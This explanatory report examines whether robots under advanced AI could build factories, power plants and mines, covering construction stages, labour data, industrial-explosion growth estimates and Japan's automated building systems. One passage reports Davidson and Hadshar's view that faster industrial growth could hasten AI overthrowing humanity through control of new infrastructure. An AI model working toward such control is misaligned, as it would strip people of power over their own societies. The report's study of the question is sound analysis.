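# Can robots build factories, power plants and mines?

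## How a factory, a power plant or a mine is built

Robotic construction means using machines that sense their surroundings and choose their own movements to do building work that people now do by driving machines or using hand tools. This report covers its use in heavy industry, the plants that produce materials, energy and machinery, such as steelworks, chip factories, power stations and mines. Software already runs much of the work inside these plants once they open, but building them still takes hundreds or thousands of people on site for years. Forecasts of very fast growth in automated industry assume that this will change.

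Builders take nearly every industrial project through the same sequence. They start with *groundwork*, which is all the work done before anything stands on the site: clearing and leveling the land, digging trenches, and burying pipes and cables. Next they pour foundations and a floor, raise a frame, and enclose it. The frame, floors, walls and roof, without equipment, are the *structural shell*. The work inside the shell is *fit-out*, in which builders run power, pipes and ducts, then install and connect the equipment and test it until the plant runs.

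### The stages

Groundwork starts with surveyors, who mark out boundaries and levels. Machine operators then do most of the remaining work. Bulldozers strip trees and topsoil, excavators dig, trucks carry the spoil to areas that need filling, and graders and rollers leave a flat, compacted surface. The scale can be very large. NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, a US government review of a planned chip campus, describes fill and grading over more than 1,000 acres and the removal of bedrock as well as soil. Many earthmoving machines already have positioning systems that hold the blade at the designed level while the operator steers. Trenches are harder to mechanise fully. An excavator digs the trench, but pipelayers and labourers often climb in to bed the pipe, join the lengths and check the joints.

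Foundations carry the weight of the building and its machinery down to firm ground. Where the soil is weak, a rig drives or drills piles. Carpenters build formwork, the moulds that hold wet concrete, and ironworkers place and tie steel reinforcing bar (rebar) inside it. Trucks and pumps bring the concrete. On a big open floor, a laser-guided screed levels the surface and finishers smooth it with power trowels. Placing and tying rebar is still slow handwork on many sites, although machines for it have existed for decades. *DOE NP2010 Nuclear Power Plant Construction Infrastructure Assessment* (D'Olier, Bubb and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes Japanese machines that assemble flat mats and wall panels of rebar with about half the usual labour.

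A fabrication shop cuts and drills the steel members for the frame and sends them to the site. A crane operator lifts each piece, and ironworkers standing on the structure or in a boom lift guide it in, line up the holes and fasten it. Cladding crews and roofers then add the walls and roof. For plain sheds, contractors often cast concrete wall panels on the finished floor and stand them upright with a crane. In both methods, workers guide each piece through the last few centimetres and bolt it in place.

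Fit-out brings in the widest range of trades. Pipefitters hang and weld pipe. Electricians mount cable trays and conduit, pull cable through them and connect both ends. Sheet-metal workers put up air ducts, boilermakers assemble pressure vessels, and millwrights set heavy machines on their bases and align the shafts. Insulators wrap what the others have finished. These crews have lifts, hoists, winches and, for large pipe, automatic welding machines, but much of the work still requires a person to reach an awkward spot with a handheld tool.

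Fit-out ends with commissioning, when technicians test the assembled plant and get it working. They flush and pressure-test pipes, check circuits, start each system alone and then run the systems together. Some of this is measurement and judgement at a screen, and the rest involves opening valves, tightening leaking joints and replacing failed parts. For a nuclear unit, D'Olier and colleagues allowed 12 to 18 months for site preparation, 36 to 42 months from first concrete to fuel loading, and 6 to 12 months for commissioning.

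In practice the stages overlap. Nuclear builders leave the roof off for as long as they can, so that a crane can lower equipment into rooms before the ceiling closes over them. The crane in the 2005 study has to place loads of up to 1,200 tons at a distance of 130 feet. Many of those loads are prefabricated modules, sections of plant that a factory assembles and tests before shipping them for connection on site. Modules are now so central to some reactors that Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, use the placing of large structural modules as milestones when they compare one project's progress with another's. (The AP1000 is a large reactor design from the US company Westinghouse.)

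### How the kinds of plant differ

The simplest case is a warehouse-like factory, a large shed on a flat slab with modest services. The owner bolts down the machinery afterwards, so groundwork, foundations and shell make up much of the job. The earthmoving alone can be substantial. At a 130-acre factory site in the US Southwest, the contractor, Sundt, plans to move about 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock, according to *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* in the construction magazine ENR.

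SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, divides the construction of a chip factory, or fab, into three stages: the core and shell; the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems; and the installation of production tools and their connection to utilities. Fit-out, as defined above, covers the last two. ConstructConnect, a construction-data firm, puts each of Micron's planned fabs at 1.2 million square feet, half of it cleanroom, and expects up to 4,200 workers a day on the campus at the peak. A typical fab holds about 2,000 production tools with some 50 utility connections each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. That comes to around 100,000 connections for gases, chemicals, water, power, exhaust and drains.

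Connecting the tools in a chip factory, or fab, takes a separate workforce. In an environmental assessment of Intel's Ocotillo site in Arizona, NIST expected about 2,700 pieces of equipment for each of two new fabs and some 1,950 additional workers on site to install equipment. The trade site AMTS reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed the start of production at its first Arizona fab to 2025 and blamed a shortage of people who knew how to install equipment in such a building. Refineries and chemical plants are also densely packed with equipment, but much of it stands outdoors on steel racks, and pipework is a large part of the job.

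Power stations differ in how much work they require on site. A gas-fired station centres on a few very large machines that arrive nearly complete from a factory. A coal-fired station also has a boiler that crews assemble on site. A nuclear unit needs more material and more inspection. D'Olier and colleagues estimated that one unit would take 460,000 cubic yards of concrete, about 130 miles of pipe and nearly 1,300 miles of power cable and control wire. They also expected 40 quality-control inspectors on site at the peak, because every safety-related weld and concrete pour must be shown to meet a nuclear standard.

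Solar farms have almost no buildings. Crews drive steel posts in long rows, bolt racks to them, fix panels to the racks and lay cables in trenches back to a substation. They repeat these few operations thousands of times on open ground, which helps explain why contractors have tried self-driving machines there early. ENR mentions that the contractor Bechtel used self-driving excavators to dig trenches on Texas solar projects. It also mentions self-driving pile-drivers on other jobs and self-driving loaders that carried panels to where they were installed at a farm in western New York.

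Earthmoving continues throughout the life of an open-pit mine. Miners strip soil and barren rock to reach the ore, then drill, blast, load and haul with machines much like the ones that opened the mine. Most of the conventional construction is elsewhere on the property, in the workshops and in the processing plant, whose crushers, mills and conveyors make it more like a refinery than the pit.

An underground mine begins with a shaft or a sloping tunnel, which crews extend a few metres at a time. They drill the rock face, load the holes with explosives, blast, clear the fumes, carry out the broken rock, and secure the new roof with bolts or sprayed concrete before going further. Space is tight, and satellite positioning does not work underground. Crews have to extend ventilation, drainage and power as the face advances, so digging and installation continue side by side for years.

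### Where the money and the hours go

Two estimates of the building's share of a chip fab's cost agree fairly well. Tom's Hardware, quoting an industry speaker, puts the structure of a leading-edge fab at $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion. Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20% to 30% of the plant's cost, and says close to two-thirds of that goes to services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water. Quartz's figures leave roughly 7% to 10% of the total for groundwork, foundations and shell. Most of the remaining cost is for production tools made in other factories, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many people work on the site or what they do there.

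In nuclear plants, too, equipment costs more than structures. *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017) reproduces an estimate for a pair of AP1000 reactors in which civil and structural work takes 15% of the capital cost, mechanical equipment and its installation 28%, and electrical and control equipment 5%. Design, engineering and management take another 23%, and the owner's costs and a reserve for overruns make up the rest. Two other estimates in the review put structures at 17% and 20%. Concrete structures require a lot of labour for their price, since labour accounts for 58% of the cost of concrete in the review, compared with 32% for steel.

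Labour hours would be a better measure than money of the work robots would have to replace, but figures for hours are harder to find. D'Olier and colleagues estimated that one nuclear unit takes eight million hours of craft labour, with 1,600 craft workers on site at the peak. Tom's Hardware gives 30 to 40 million hours for a fab, four to five times as many, though the two totals may not count the same groups of workers. The nuclear study also lists the peak workforce by trade, so the workers can be roughly grouped by construction stage.

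| Trades at the peak of one nuclear unit | Share of craft workers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly fit-out: electricians and instrument fitters, pipefitters, boilermakers, millwrights, sheet-metal workers, insulators | 47% | 750 |
| Mainly foundations and shell: ironworkers, carpenters, masons | 30% | 480 |
| Machine operators and drivers, at any stage | 11% | 180 |
| General labourers and painters, at any stage | 12% | 190 |

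The grouping is approximate, and the table shows the number of workers at the busiest moment, so it understates the earthmoving crews, most of whom have left by then. Multiplying its percentages by eight million hours would give false precision. The estimate was made before construction of any of these designs had begun in the United States, and it assumed high productivity. D'Olier and colleagues warn that labour and construction time often doubled on earlier projects, where builders started with unfinished designs.

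The peak nuclear workforce of 2,400 includes 800 supervisors, inspectors, engineers, schedulers, storekeepers and owner's staff, in addition to the craft workers. Energy Analytics similarly puts skilled trades at 50% to 60% of the nuclear workforce during new construction. Some of the other workers do jobs they could do from an office in another city.

The weakest figures are for groundwork. Cost studies usually include it under "structures" or "civil work", and some leave it out because they assume the site is already prepared. Dawson and Sabharwall caution against comparing published breakdowns for similar reasons. Comparable breakdowns for solar farms and mines are hard to find. Still, the evidence suggests that in plants dense with equipment, fit-out employs more people at the peak than foundations and shell do. This matters because self-driving machines are most advanced in earthmoving.

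### From mechanised to operator-free

"Automated" can describe anything from a power tool to an empty cab, so it helps to separate four levels:

- **Mechanised** work is work that a powered machine does while a person operates it, as on a ride-on lawnmower. Most excavators and cranes belong here.
- **Teleoperated** machines have a driver at a distance. A hobbyist flying a camera drone is a familiar case, and demolition crews steer small breaking machines the same way.
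- Under **supervised autonomy** the machine works by itself while a person stands ready to take over, like a car that steers and brakes on the motorway with the driver watching the road.
- An **operator-free** machine has nobody in the cab and calls for remote help when it gets stuck, as a driverless taxi does. Haul trucks at some large mines run this way.

Each level describes one machine and gives little information about the site around it. At the Southwest factory site, excavators running on software from the start-up Bedrock Robotics load trucks that people drive, and Sundt's project manager estimated that these excavators account for about 10% of utilisation there. Teleoperation can also clear a site of people without saving any labour, since the drivers still operate the machines from a desk.

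Much building work is not on the ladder at all, because no machine ordinarily does it. Workers tie rebar in crowded corners, join pipe in trenches and connect cables inside cabinets by hand. Automating an excavator means replacing the driver's eyes and decisions, but automating the electrician's work also requires building an actuator, the part of a machine that moves or applies force, that can reach inside the cabinet and do the job.

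How much of the building work robots can do depends on what one assumes about AI. Present systems can be judged by what machines already do on working sites and how much help they need. A much stronger assumption is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely. Such AI could presumably drive any machine that a skilled person can drive over a video link, so poor control software would no longer be the main obstacle. It is an open question which stages, from clearing the ground to commissioning the plant, could then run with nobody on site, and which would still need manual work because suitable machines don't exist, cost too much or break down too often.

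## The case that robotic construction is ordinary engineering

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the optimistic case in a series of posts and a shorter essay in 2026. He argues that, given AGI, developing robots that can build factories, power plants and mines would take a great deal of engineering but no new science, and that the lack of suitable machines would do little to slow an industrial build-up. Some steps of his argument are much better supported than others.

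### From remote work to machine control

People already drive vehicles, pilot submersibles and perform surgery remotely, so AI that can do any remote job should be able to do the same, given suitable machinery. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) adds that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, and that a system with these skills has what it needs to operate machines. Binder expects it to learn unfamiliar controls at least as readily as people, who become passable within hours and proficient within months.

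How much this step proves depends on what counts as a remote job. If driving an excavator over a video link counts, AGI can drive excavators by definition. If only desk work counts, the step is a prediction that an AI that can do desk work will also be able to operate machines. Binder accepts that an AI could in principle master desk work and still be unable to operate machines, but he thinks AI development is unlikely to go that way.

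He also answers two technical objections. The first is that large models are too slow for work that needs quick, fine control of force. He expects developers to keep pairing them with faster controllers, as several robotics companies do now. The second concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled tradesmen have but can't put into words. Binder replies that remote jobs depend on tacit knowledge too, so an AI able to do all of them must have some way of acquiring it.

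A machine also has to be physically capable of the work. Binder points out that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Neither spread to most workplaces, because engineers had to program every motion of an industrial arm in advance, at great cost, and a remote operator was worth paying for only where a person could not go. He thinks the hardware could have done much more with a cheap, intelligent controller.

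### Why the early stages look tractable

Binder then applies this reasoning to groundwork, foundations and the structural shell. Powered machines already do most of the heavy work in these stages. Binder describes the remaining handwork, such as tying rebar and bolting steel, as coarse because the pieces are large and machines supply the force. Industrial builders also have much more freedom than housing and office builders to choose flat sites near transport and repeat a few designs.

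Nobody sells a general construction robot that could take over these jobs. Binder thinks companies had no reason to develop one because no controller was smart enough to run it. Engineers already have arms that place tools accurately and vehicles that cross rough ground. They would need to combine the two, choose the right sizes and tools, and make the result survive weather and dirt. Binder offers only rough sketches of these machines, but he calls the remaining work "ordinary engineering, not a barrier in principle".

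This account of the missing robots is plausible but hard to confirm. Poor control would keep a construction robot off the market, and so would a high price, frequent breakdowns or too few buyers. Teleoperation hasn't shown which of these is the obstacle. A remote driver supplies the intelligence that software lacks but, as Binder points out, still draws a wage, so the contractor saves nothing. Contractors might therefore not use remotely driven robots for trench work and steel erection even if control were the only thing holding back autonomous ones. For the same reason, builders have had little reason to find out how well such machines would hold up on an ordinary site.

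Binder admits to a larger gap, that he has not assessed each construction task rigorously. Such an assessment, he writes, would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, then ask whether a different building method avoids the problem in each hard one. He relies instead on a general judgement that the tasks "look like the kind of thing automated machines can do", and that judgement covers only the early stages. He treats fit-out separately, as work closer to maintenance and repair, and is less confident about parts of it. In plants dense with equipment, the argument is therefore strongest for the stages that employ fewer people at the peak.

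### How much of the work needs hands

Binder offers numbers for the automated economy as a whole. He uses US input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to work out which industries an automated economy would need in order to keep expanding. This excludes consumer goods and most services, leaving mainly construction, machinery, metals, electronics and energy. He then breaks the occupations in those industries into activities using O*NET, a US Labor Department database of what each job involves. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities by what automating them would take.

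| What the task requires | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| No body: a remote worker could do it, or the automated economy does not need it | Just over half |
| Operating a machine, such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Perception: reading an instrument, measuring a part, judging by eye | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

The tasks in the first row that someone still has to do are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. For machine operation, Binder would add sensors to the existing machine and let an AI supply the control signals. Fixed instruments and small mobile robots could handle most of the perception tasks. The remaining third of tasks is manual, and Binder divides it by where the work happens. Factory jobs make up half of it (about 17% of all tasks), outdoor field work 32% (about 11%), and maintenance and repair 18% (about 6%). Factories are the easiest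 setting because engineers can design them to remove variation. Field machines have to move around and cope with weather and irregular ground, while repair crews face unpredictable faults in cramped places. The maintenance class includes many of the people who install new equipment.

These shares are at best a rough guide to a building site. They count activities and people, not hours. If an electrician's listed activities include several kinds of record-keeping that together take half an hour a day, the count makes the job look less manual than it is. The shares also describe the whole industrial economy, in which half of the manual work is in factories. Construction is probably more manual than that average. In D'Olier and colleagues' estimate of a nuclear workforce, two-thirds of the 2,400 people at the peak were craft workers. Only 180 of the 2,400, or 7.5%, were machine operators and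 drivers, close to Binder's 6%.

### Why growth forecasts depend on construction

Binder's larger claim is that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today an owner who builds more factories must also find people to staff them. If machines can do all the work, the economy can put its output into more machines and factories, and growth is then limited by how fast these can reproduce themselves.

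*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first post in Binder's series, estimates that speed from input-output tables covering 398 US industries. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and people consume nothing, all output has to go to one of three uses:

*x = Ax + Dx + gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ax* is what production uses up, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel. *Dx* replaces capital that wears out, and *gKx* is the new capital that growth requires. Only one value of *g* satisfies the equation when every industry produces something, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

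With plants running at today's hours, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.56 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. If plants run around the clock with realistic downtime, the rate rises to 0.79 and the doubling time falls to about ten and a half months. Both estimates include the cost of replacing workers, at $30,000 for a robot body plus computing. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the round-the-clock case rises to a year and a half.

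Construction is the largest sector in this economy. Its share of output rises from 4.7% today to 19.5%, while machinery's rises from 1.1% to 17.1%. Structures make up about half the capital the economy has to build. If robots could staff factories but not build them, the economy would soon have too few builders to keep growing at this pace.

Building also takes time, and the materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing. At a 5% cost of capital, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the cost of a structure. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same resources could have more than doubled in that time. Binder therefore recalculates the growth rate with a delay before structures become productive. The rates below assume round-the-clock operation and no delay for equipment.

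| Average wait before structures become productive | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 11.4 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 12.2 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 13.9 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17.0 |

The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually and install the last of them just before the plant opens. The bottom row therefore corresponds to projects that take four years. Most factories take one to two years, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut the usual time to three to six months. Nuclear plants take much longer. The allowances in the 2005 nuclear study add up to between four and a half and six years if the stages run one after another, so the average wait would be longer than the one in the bottom row.

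In the version Binder considers most realistic, structures are delayed by six months and equipment by one month, mining becomes more expensive, and renewable energy replaces fossil fuels. With round-the-clock operation, that economy doubles every 1.2 years. Consumption slows growth further, and Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The first doubling would also take longer than later ones, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and almost no robots. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

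Slow building therefore lengthens the doubling time by months. It would be more serious if construction still needed nearly as many people as it does now, because every rate in the table assumes that machines have replaced all human labour.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They label it a rough research note. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, using cameras and microphones to advise each person in real time. They estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly 2 times from better individual work, 3 times from better-run firms and 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines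 do the building, using nanotechnology.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time for the second stage in two ways. The first compares the value that US manufacturers produce each year with the value of their plant and machinery. The ratio is about one to two, which suggests a doubling in two years, and they expect better management by AI to cut that to about a year or less. The second is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself, which is five months for a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. They lengthen this estimate to between one and two years, largely because robot numbers can't double every five months unless someone also builds new factories within weeks. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

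The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, which they trust more, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. Davidson and Hadshar's note is also inconsistent, giving around a year for the first doubling in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

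### When people still do a tenth of the work

Full automation of a building site may not be necessary, at least at first. Binder argues that if machines cut the labour needed for each project to a tenth, the existing construction workforce could support ten times as much building. Similarly, he calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He guesses that today's machines, even under AGI control, would be unable to do a few percent of all physical production tasks. At 3%, the limit would be about 33-fold.

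Ten times as much construction as now would support Binder's fast-growing economy only until it was about 2.4 times as large as today's, which would take roughly 15 months at one doubling a year. Construction takes up about four times its present share of output in that economy, so even at today's size it would need four times as much construction as now. Binder warns against reading his output shares too literally, since prices would change, but the calculation suggests that builders would have to keep reducing the human share as the economy grew. He expects this to happen, with AI helping to redesign the robots while people do the work the robots can't yet do.

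The tenfold figure also assumes that any worker can do any of the remaining work. If they can't, the scarcest trade limits the number of projects, however much labour robots save on average. At the nuclear project's peak, 750 of its 1,600 craft workers were in fit-out trades such as electrical work and pipefitting. If robots did everything except those trades, labour per plant would fall by just over half, so the same 1,600 people could in principle staff about two plants at once. But if the ironworkers, carpenters and machine operators could not do electrical work or fit pipe, the 750 fit-out workers would still be enough for only one plant, and building would not speed up.

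The tasks left to people are likely to be uneven in this way. Binder expects the hardest tasks to automate to be those that workers do by feel in confined places and those that involve handling cables and other floppy materials. These belong mostly to the fit-out trades. He suggests that AI direction could make people productive at unfamiliar manual work with little training, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. That seems reasonable for pulling cable through a tray, but less convincing for a safety-related weld in a nuclear plant, which requires trained manual skill as well as good instructions.

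Many of the same people are also needed to maintain existing facilities. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that power grids, water systems, data centres and factories depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and heating and cooling technicians. Hiring these workers for new projects takes them away from plants that are already running. Every new plant also adds to their maintenance load, unless robots can do that work.

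Ten sites with a tenth of the usual crew need the same number of people as one site does now, but the remaining jobs may come up at inconvenient times and far apart. An electrician whom each site needs for two hours a week could serve ten sites in the same industrial park, but not ten sites in ten states. Even an experienced company can run short of skilled workers, as TSMC did with equipment installers in Arizona. Clustering projects and scheduling them together would help, and AI should be good at scheduling. But the tenfold figure leaves out travel and waiting, so it is an upper limit for a workforce of fixed size.

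### What proponents say is at stake

Proponents care about construction speed mainly because it would affect military power. That power has long depended on how much a country can manufacture, which has depended on its workers. Binder argues that a state with a small population and an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a populous state without one. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production. If slower construction lengthened the doubling time to 17 months, as in the slowest case in the table above, the same lead would mean about 2.7 times the production.

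Within countries, Binder worries about political accountability. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation could put every state in that position. The same machines could build houses and hospitals. He thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American, if politics allowed it.

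Davidson and Hadshar add that faster industrial growth could bring forward the danger of AI overthrowing humanity, because many of the ways it might do so involve controlling new physical infrastructure. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

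Binder doubts that governments could restrict robots for long. He argues that if one US state did so, construction would move to another, and that a country that refused the technology would fall behind one that accepted it. His argument is about incentives, and he assumes that the more permissive places could build quickly.

### Possible and likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of a podcast interview with Binder, comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Grilo does not elaborate, but the distinction is sound, because the von Neumann rate is a maximum and the calculation assumes full automation. Binder acknowledges this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this prediction may be right but is "a claim about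 technology rather than economics".

The economists Moll and Imas dispute that framing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, because AI will affect the economy with "long and variable lags". They hold this view even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and say that the explosion in capabilities is already happening. They point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

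Part of this disagreement is about what to measure and when to start measuring. Moll and Imas forecast GDP over a fixed period. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything. He also starts measuring when AGI arrives, which he says could be 2030 or 2050. Both forecasts could be right if AGI arrives late in Moll and Imas's period. If it arrives soon, they disagree about how quickly capable AI leads to working plants, and construction is one of the places where the delay would occur.

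The Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent for a tenfold acceleration in growth today than some people suggest. Growth in British income per person did rise about 15-fold around that time, from 0.07% a year to about 1%. But Clancy (2026) argues in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that growth before the Industrial Revolution swung so widely that single years at ten times the average were fairly common. Such years are much rarer now. Relative to normal year-to-year swings, an equally large acceleration today would take the leading economies to only about 2.8% a year. This doesn't affect Binder's estimate, which he derives from production data and an assumption about what machines can do. Testing that assumption for building sites would require grading the work task by task, which he did not do.

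## The case that building sites resist robots

Construction firms have been trying robots on building sites for more than forty years, yet productivity has barely risen. Foundamental's *Kairotic Collapse* (2025), a commentary from an investor in the industry, puts productivity growth in construction at 0.4% a year since 2000, or about 10% over 25 years. A 30-storey office tower takes about half a million days of labour, a number that has changed little over the years, according to CREtech's *Japan Wants Robots to Help Build Its Skyscrapers*. Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, a history from the newsletter Construction Physics, points out that countries differ in how much machinery and prefabrication they use but mostly end up with similar costs. That makes it hard to blame slow productivity growth on any one country's rules or habits.

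Sceptics argue that the nature of building work makes it hard to automate. In a car factory, cars move past fixed machines that repeat the same few tasks, but a building stays still, so workers and machines have to move around it. Sakamoto and Mitsuoka, engineers at the Japanese contractor Taisei, trace several difficulties to this in *Totally Mechanized Construction System for High-Rise Buildings (T-UP System)* (1994). Building materials are heavy and come in many shapes, so the machines that handle them are large and need firm support. These machines also have to work over a wide area, and their supports have to move as the building grows.

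A robot also has to share the site with many crews, and one crew's late finish or stack of materials gets in another's way. Ground, layout and access differ from site to site, so a method that worked on the last job may need changing. Someone has to truck each robot in, set it up and find it enough work to justify the effort. Few building sites combine the repetitive tasks, controlled setting and uninterrupted work that, according to BuiltWorlds' *Construction's Roadblocks to Robotics*, suit robots best.

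Japanese contractors ran into every one of these difficulties, and their papers are the best evidence on how much each one matters.

### Robots for single tasks

Japan's construction robot programme began in the late 1970s, when labour was expensive and skilled workers were scarce. A few giant contractors had large research budgets and help from the trade ministry. In 1983 they had a machine that sprayed fireproofing onto steel, which Potter calls the world's first construction robot. By the 1990s there were more than 100 types of construction robot, including machines that finished concrete, welded, painted, inspected tiles and placed wallboard.

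These robots often did their own task very efficiently, but crews spent a lot of time setting them up and taking them down. Some could not reach into narrow spaces. The robots had to run without interruption, and safety rules kept people at a distance while they ran, which held up the other trades. Finishing a task sooner often only moved the delay elsewhere. For example, if a robot fireproofs a floor in one day instead of three but the next crew is busy until day four, the building opens no earlier.

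Between 1988 and 1990, Obayashi, another of the large contractors, tried to link design software to the making of complicated reinforcement on a 41-storey apartment building. *Automated Construction System for High-rise Reinforced Concrete Buildings*, by Wakisaka, Furuya and colleagues, reports that automating one part of the process "did not improve productivity sufficiently" and concludes that the whole project needed automating.

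### A factory on top of the building

From the mid-1980s the contractors tried to make the site suit the robots. Most of their systems put a covered factory on top of the rising building. Shimizu used its version, SMART, to build a 20-storey bank building in Nagoya between 1991 and 1994. Maeda explains how it worked in *Development and Application of the SMART System* (1994).

Crews first assembled the steel frame of the building's top storey on the ground. They fitted cranes and rails to its underside, hung protective sheets around it and raised the platform, which weighed about 1,200 tons, onto four jacking towers. Computer-controlled trolley hoists then carried columns, beams and floor slabs from the ground to their positions, while one operator supervised from a control room in the platform.

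Shimizu had redesigned the steel joints so that each piece slotted into the last and stood without anyone holding it, and the hoist then released it automatically. A laser system measured how far each column leaned, and an operator corrected the lean. Small robots welded the joints, with one worker looking after two or three robots. The cranes also placed wall panels that arrived with windows and air-conditioning equipment installed. When a floor was ready, hydraulic cylinders lifted the platform about four metres in an hour and a half, and the cycle started again. At the end, crews stripped out the machinery and lowered the frame, which became the top of the building.

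Taisei's T-UP worked in a similar way but climbed the building's central core. Obayashi's Big Canopy, designed for concrete apartment blocks, hung its roof and cranes from four masts outside the building. Kajima's factory, AMURAD, stayed at ground level. It built the top floor first, jacked it up and built the next floor underneath. *Integrated Automated/Robotic On-site Factories*, a survey of these systems, counts 30 worldwide, including six for demolition, and about 60 uses in all.

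The results below come mainly from the contractors' engineers: Maeda for SMART, Sakamoto and Mitsuoka for T-UP, Wakisaka and colleagues for Big Canopy, and, for AMURAD, Sekiguchi, Honma and colleagues in *The Development and Application of an Automatic Building Construction System*. The labour figure for T-UP is from Potter.

| System and building | Labour on site | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, 20-storey offices | About 30% less overall, 50% less in the work the system covered | Days per floor fell from 9 to 5 during the job |
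| T-UP, 33-storey offices | 70% fewer hours | 24 months planned, against 30 |
| Big Canopy, 26-storey apartments | 75% fewer workers on the structure than with ordinary methods | 24 months, against 28 |
| AMURAD, 9-storey apartments | 22% fewer workers overall, 40% fewer on the structure and temporary works | 20% shorter |

The firms had an interest in good results, and some of these figures compare the time a project took with an estimate for the usual method. Even so, savings of a fifth to a third across a whole building would be valuable. The larger figures apply only to the parts the systems covered.

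### Where the savings came from

Much of the saving had little to do with robots. *Present Circumstances of an Automated Construction System for High-Rise Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (Furuya, Shiokawa and colleagues, 2000) compares the labour needed to build the structure, with the conventional method set at 100. Using factory-cast concrete pieces and two ordinary tower cranes takes 38.6, and Big Canopy's first project took 25.6. Prefabrication therefore accounts for about 61 of the 74 points saved, and the climbing roof, special cranes and better logistics account for the other 13. Potter writes that Big Canopy needed 25% of the labour of a precast system, but in Obayashi's papers that figure is relative to conventional construction. Big Canopy needed about two-thirds of the labour of precast construction with tower cranes.

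Automatic control added even less. Obayashi decided against fully automatic assembly for Big Canopy because of the cost, and automated only part of the crane work. In a test with more automation, each crane cycle took about 5% longer than with a person at the controls but needed one fewer operator. The survey of on-site factories lists another system whose automatic mode was slower than remote control. Human operators were already good at this work, and there were few of them to replace.

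These systems also sped up only part of the job. Taisei put up the steel structure of its Yokohama tower in six months of a 24-month project, and the rest of the time went on work such as foundations and interiors. Erecting the steel instantly would have saved at most another six months.

### Why the contractors stopped

The factories took a long time to set up, typically one month and up to three in some cases, according to Potter. Maeda and Miyatake's *Improvement of a Computer Integrated and Automated Construction System for High-rise Building* describes the labour and time needed to assemble and dismantle the equipment as a major problem at Nagoya. Shimizu made this its first priority for improvement at its next big project, a 30-storey tower in Yokohama.

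A tall building could recover the lost time. ABCS, Obayashi's system for steel towers, saved two to three months on a 20-storey building and six months on a 40-storey one, according to Potter. If the saving rises linearly with height from two months at 20 storeys, each extra floor saved about six days and the system broke even at about ten storeys. Another contractor found no time saving at eight storeys, and most buildings are shorter than that.

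Recovering the cost of the equipment was harder. Kajima calculated that AMURAD would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which Potter estimates would take at least 20 years. The first AMURAD building took ten months, so eight like it built back to back would take less than seven years. The 20-year estimate must therefore be based on much larger buildings or on long gaps between projects, when the expensive equipment earns nothing. Maeda and Miyatake concede that projects as large as the Yokohama tower are not very common, and they were writing during a long recession in which clients wanted lower prices.

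Low volume also slowed improvement. Engineers had to wait months or years for results from each building, and Potter estimates that each round cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Shimizu slowed improvement further by replacing half the crew from one project to the next to train as many people as possible. According to the survey, all the systems were still experimental, so their results may understate what a mature version could have done.

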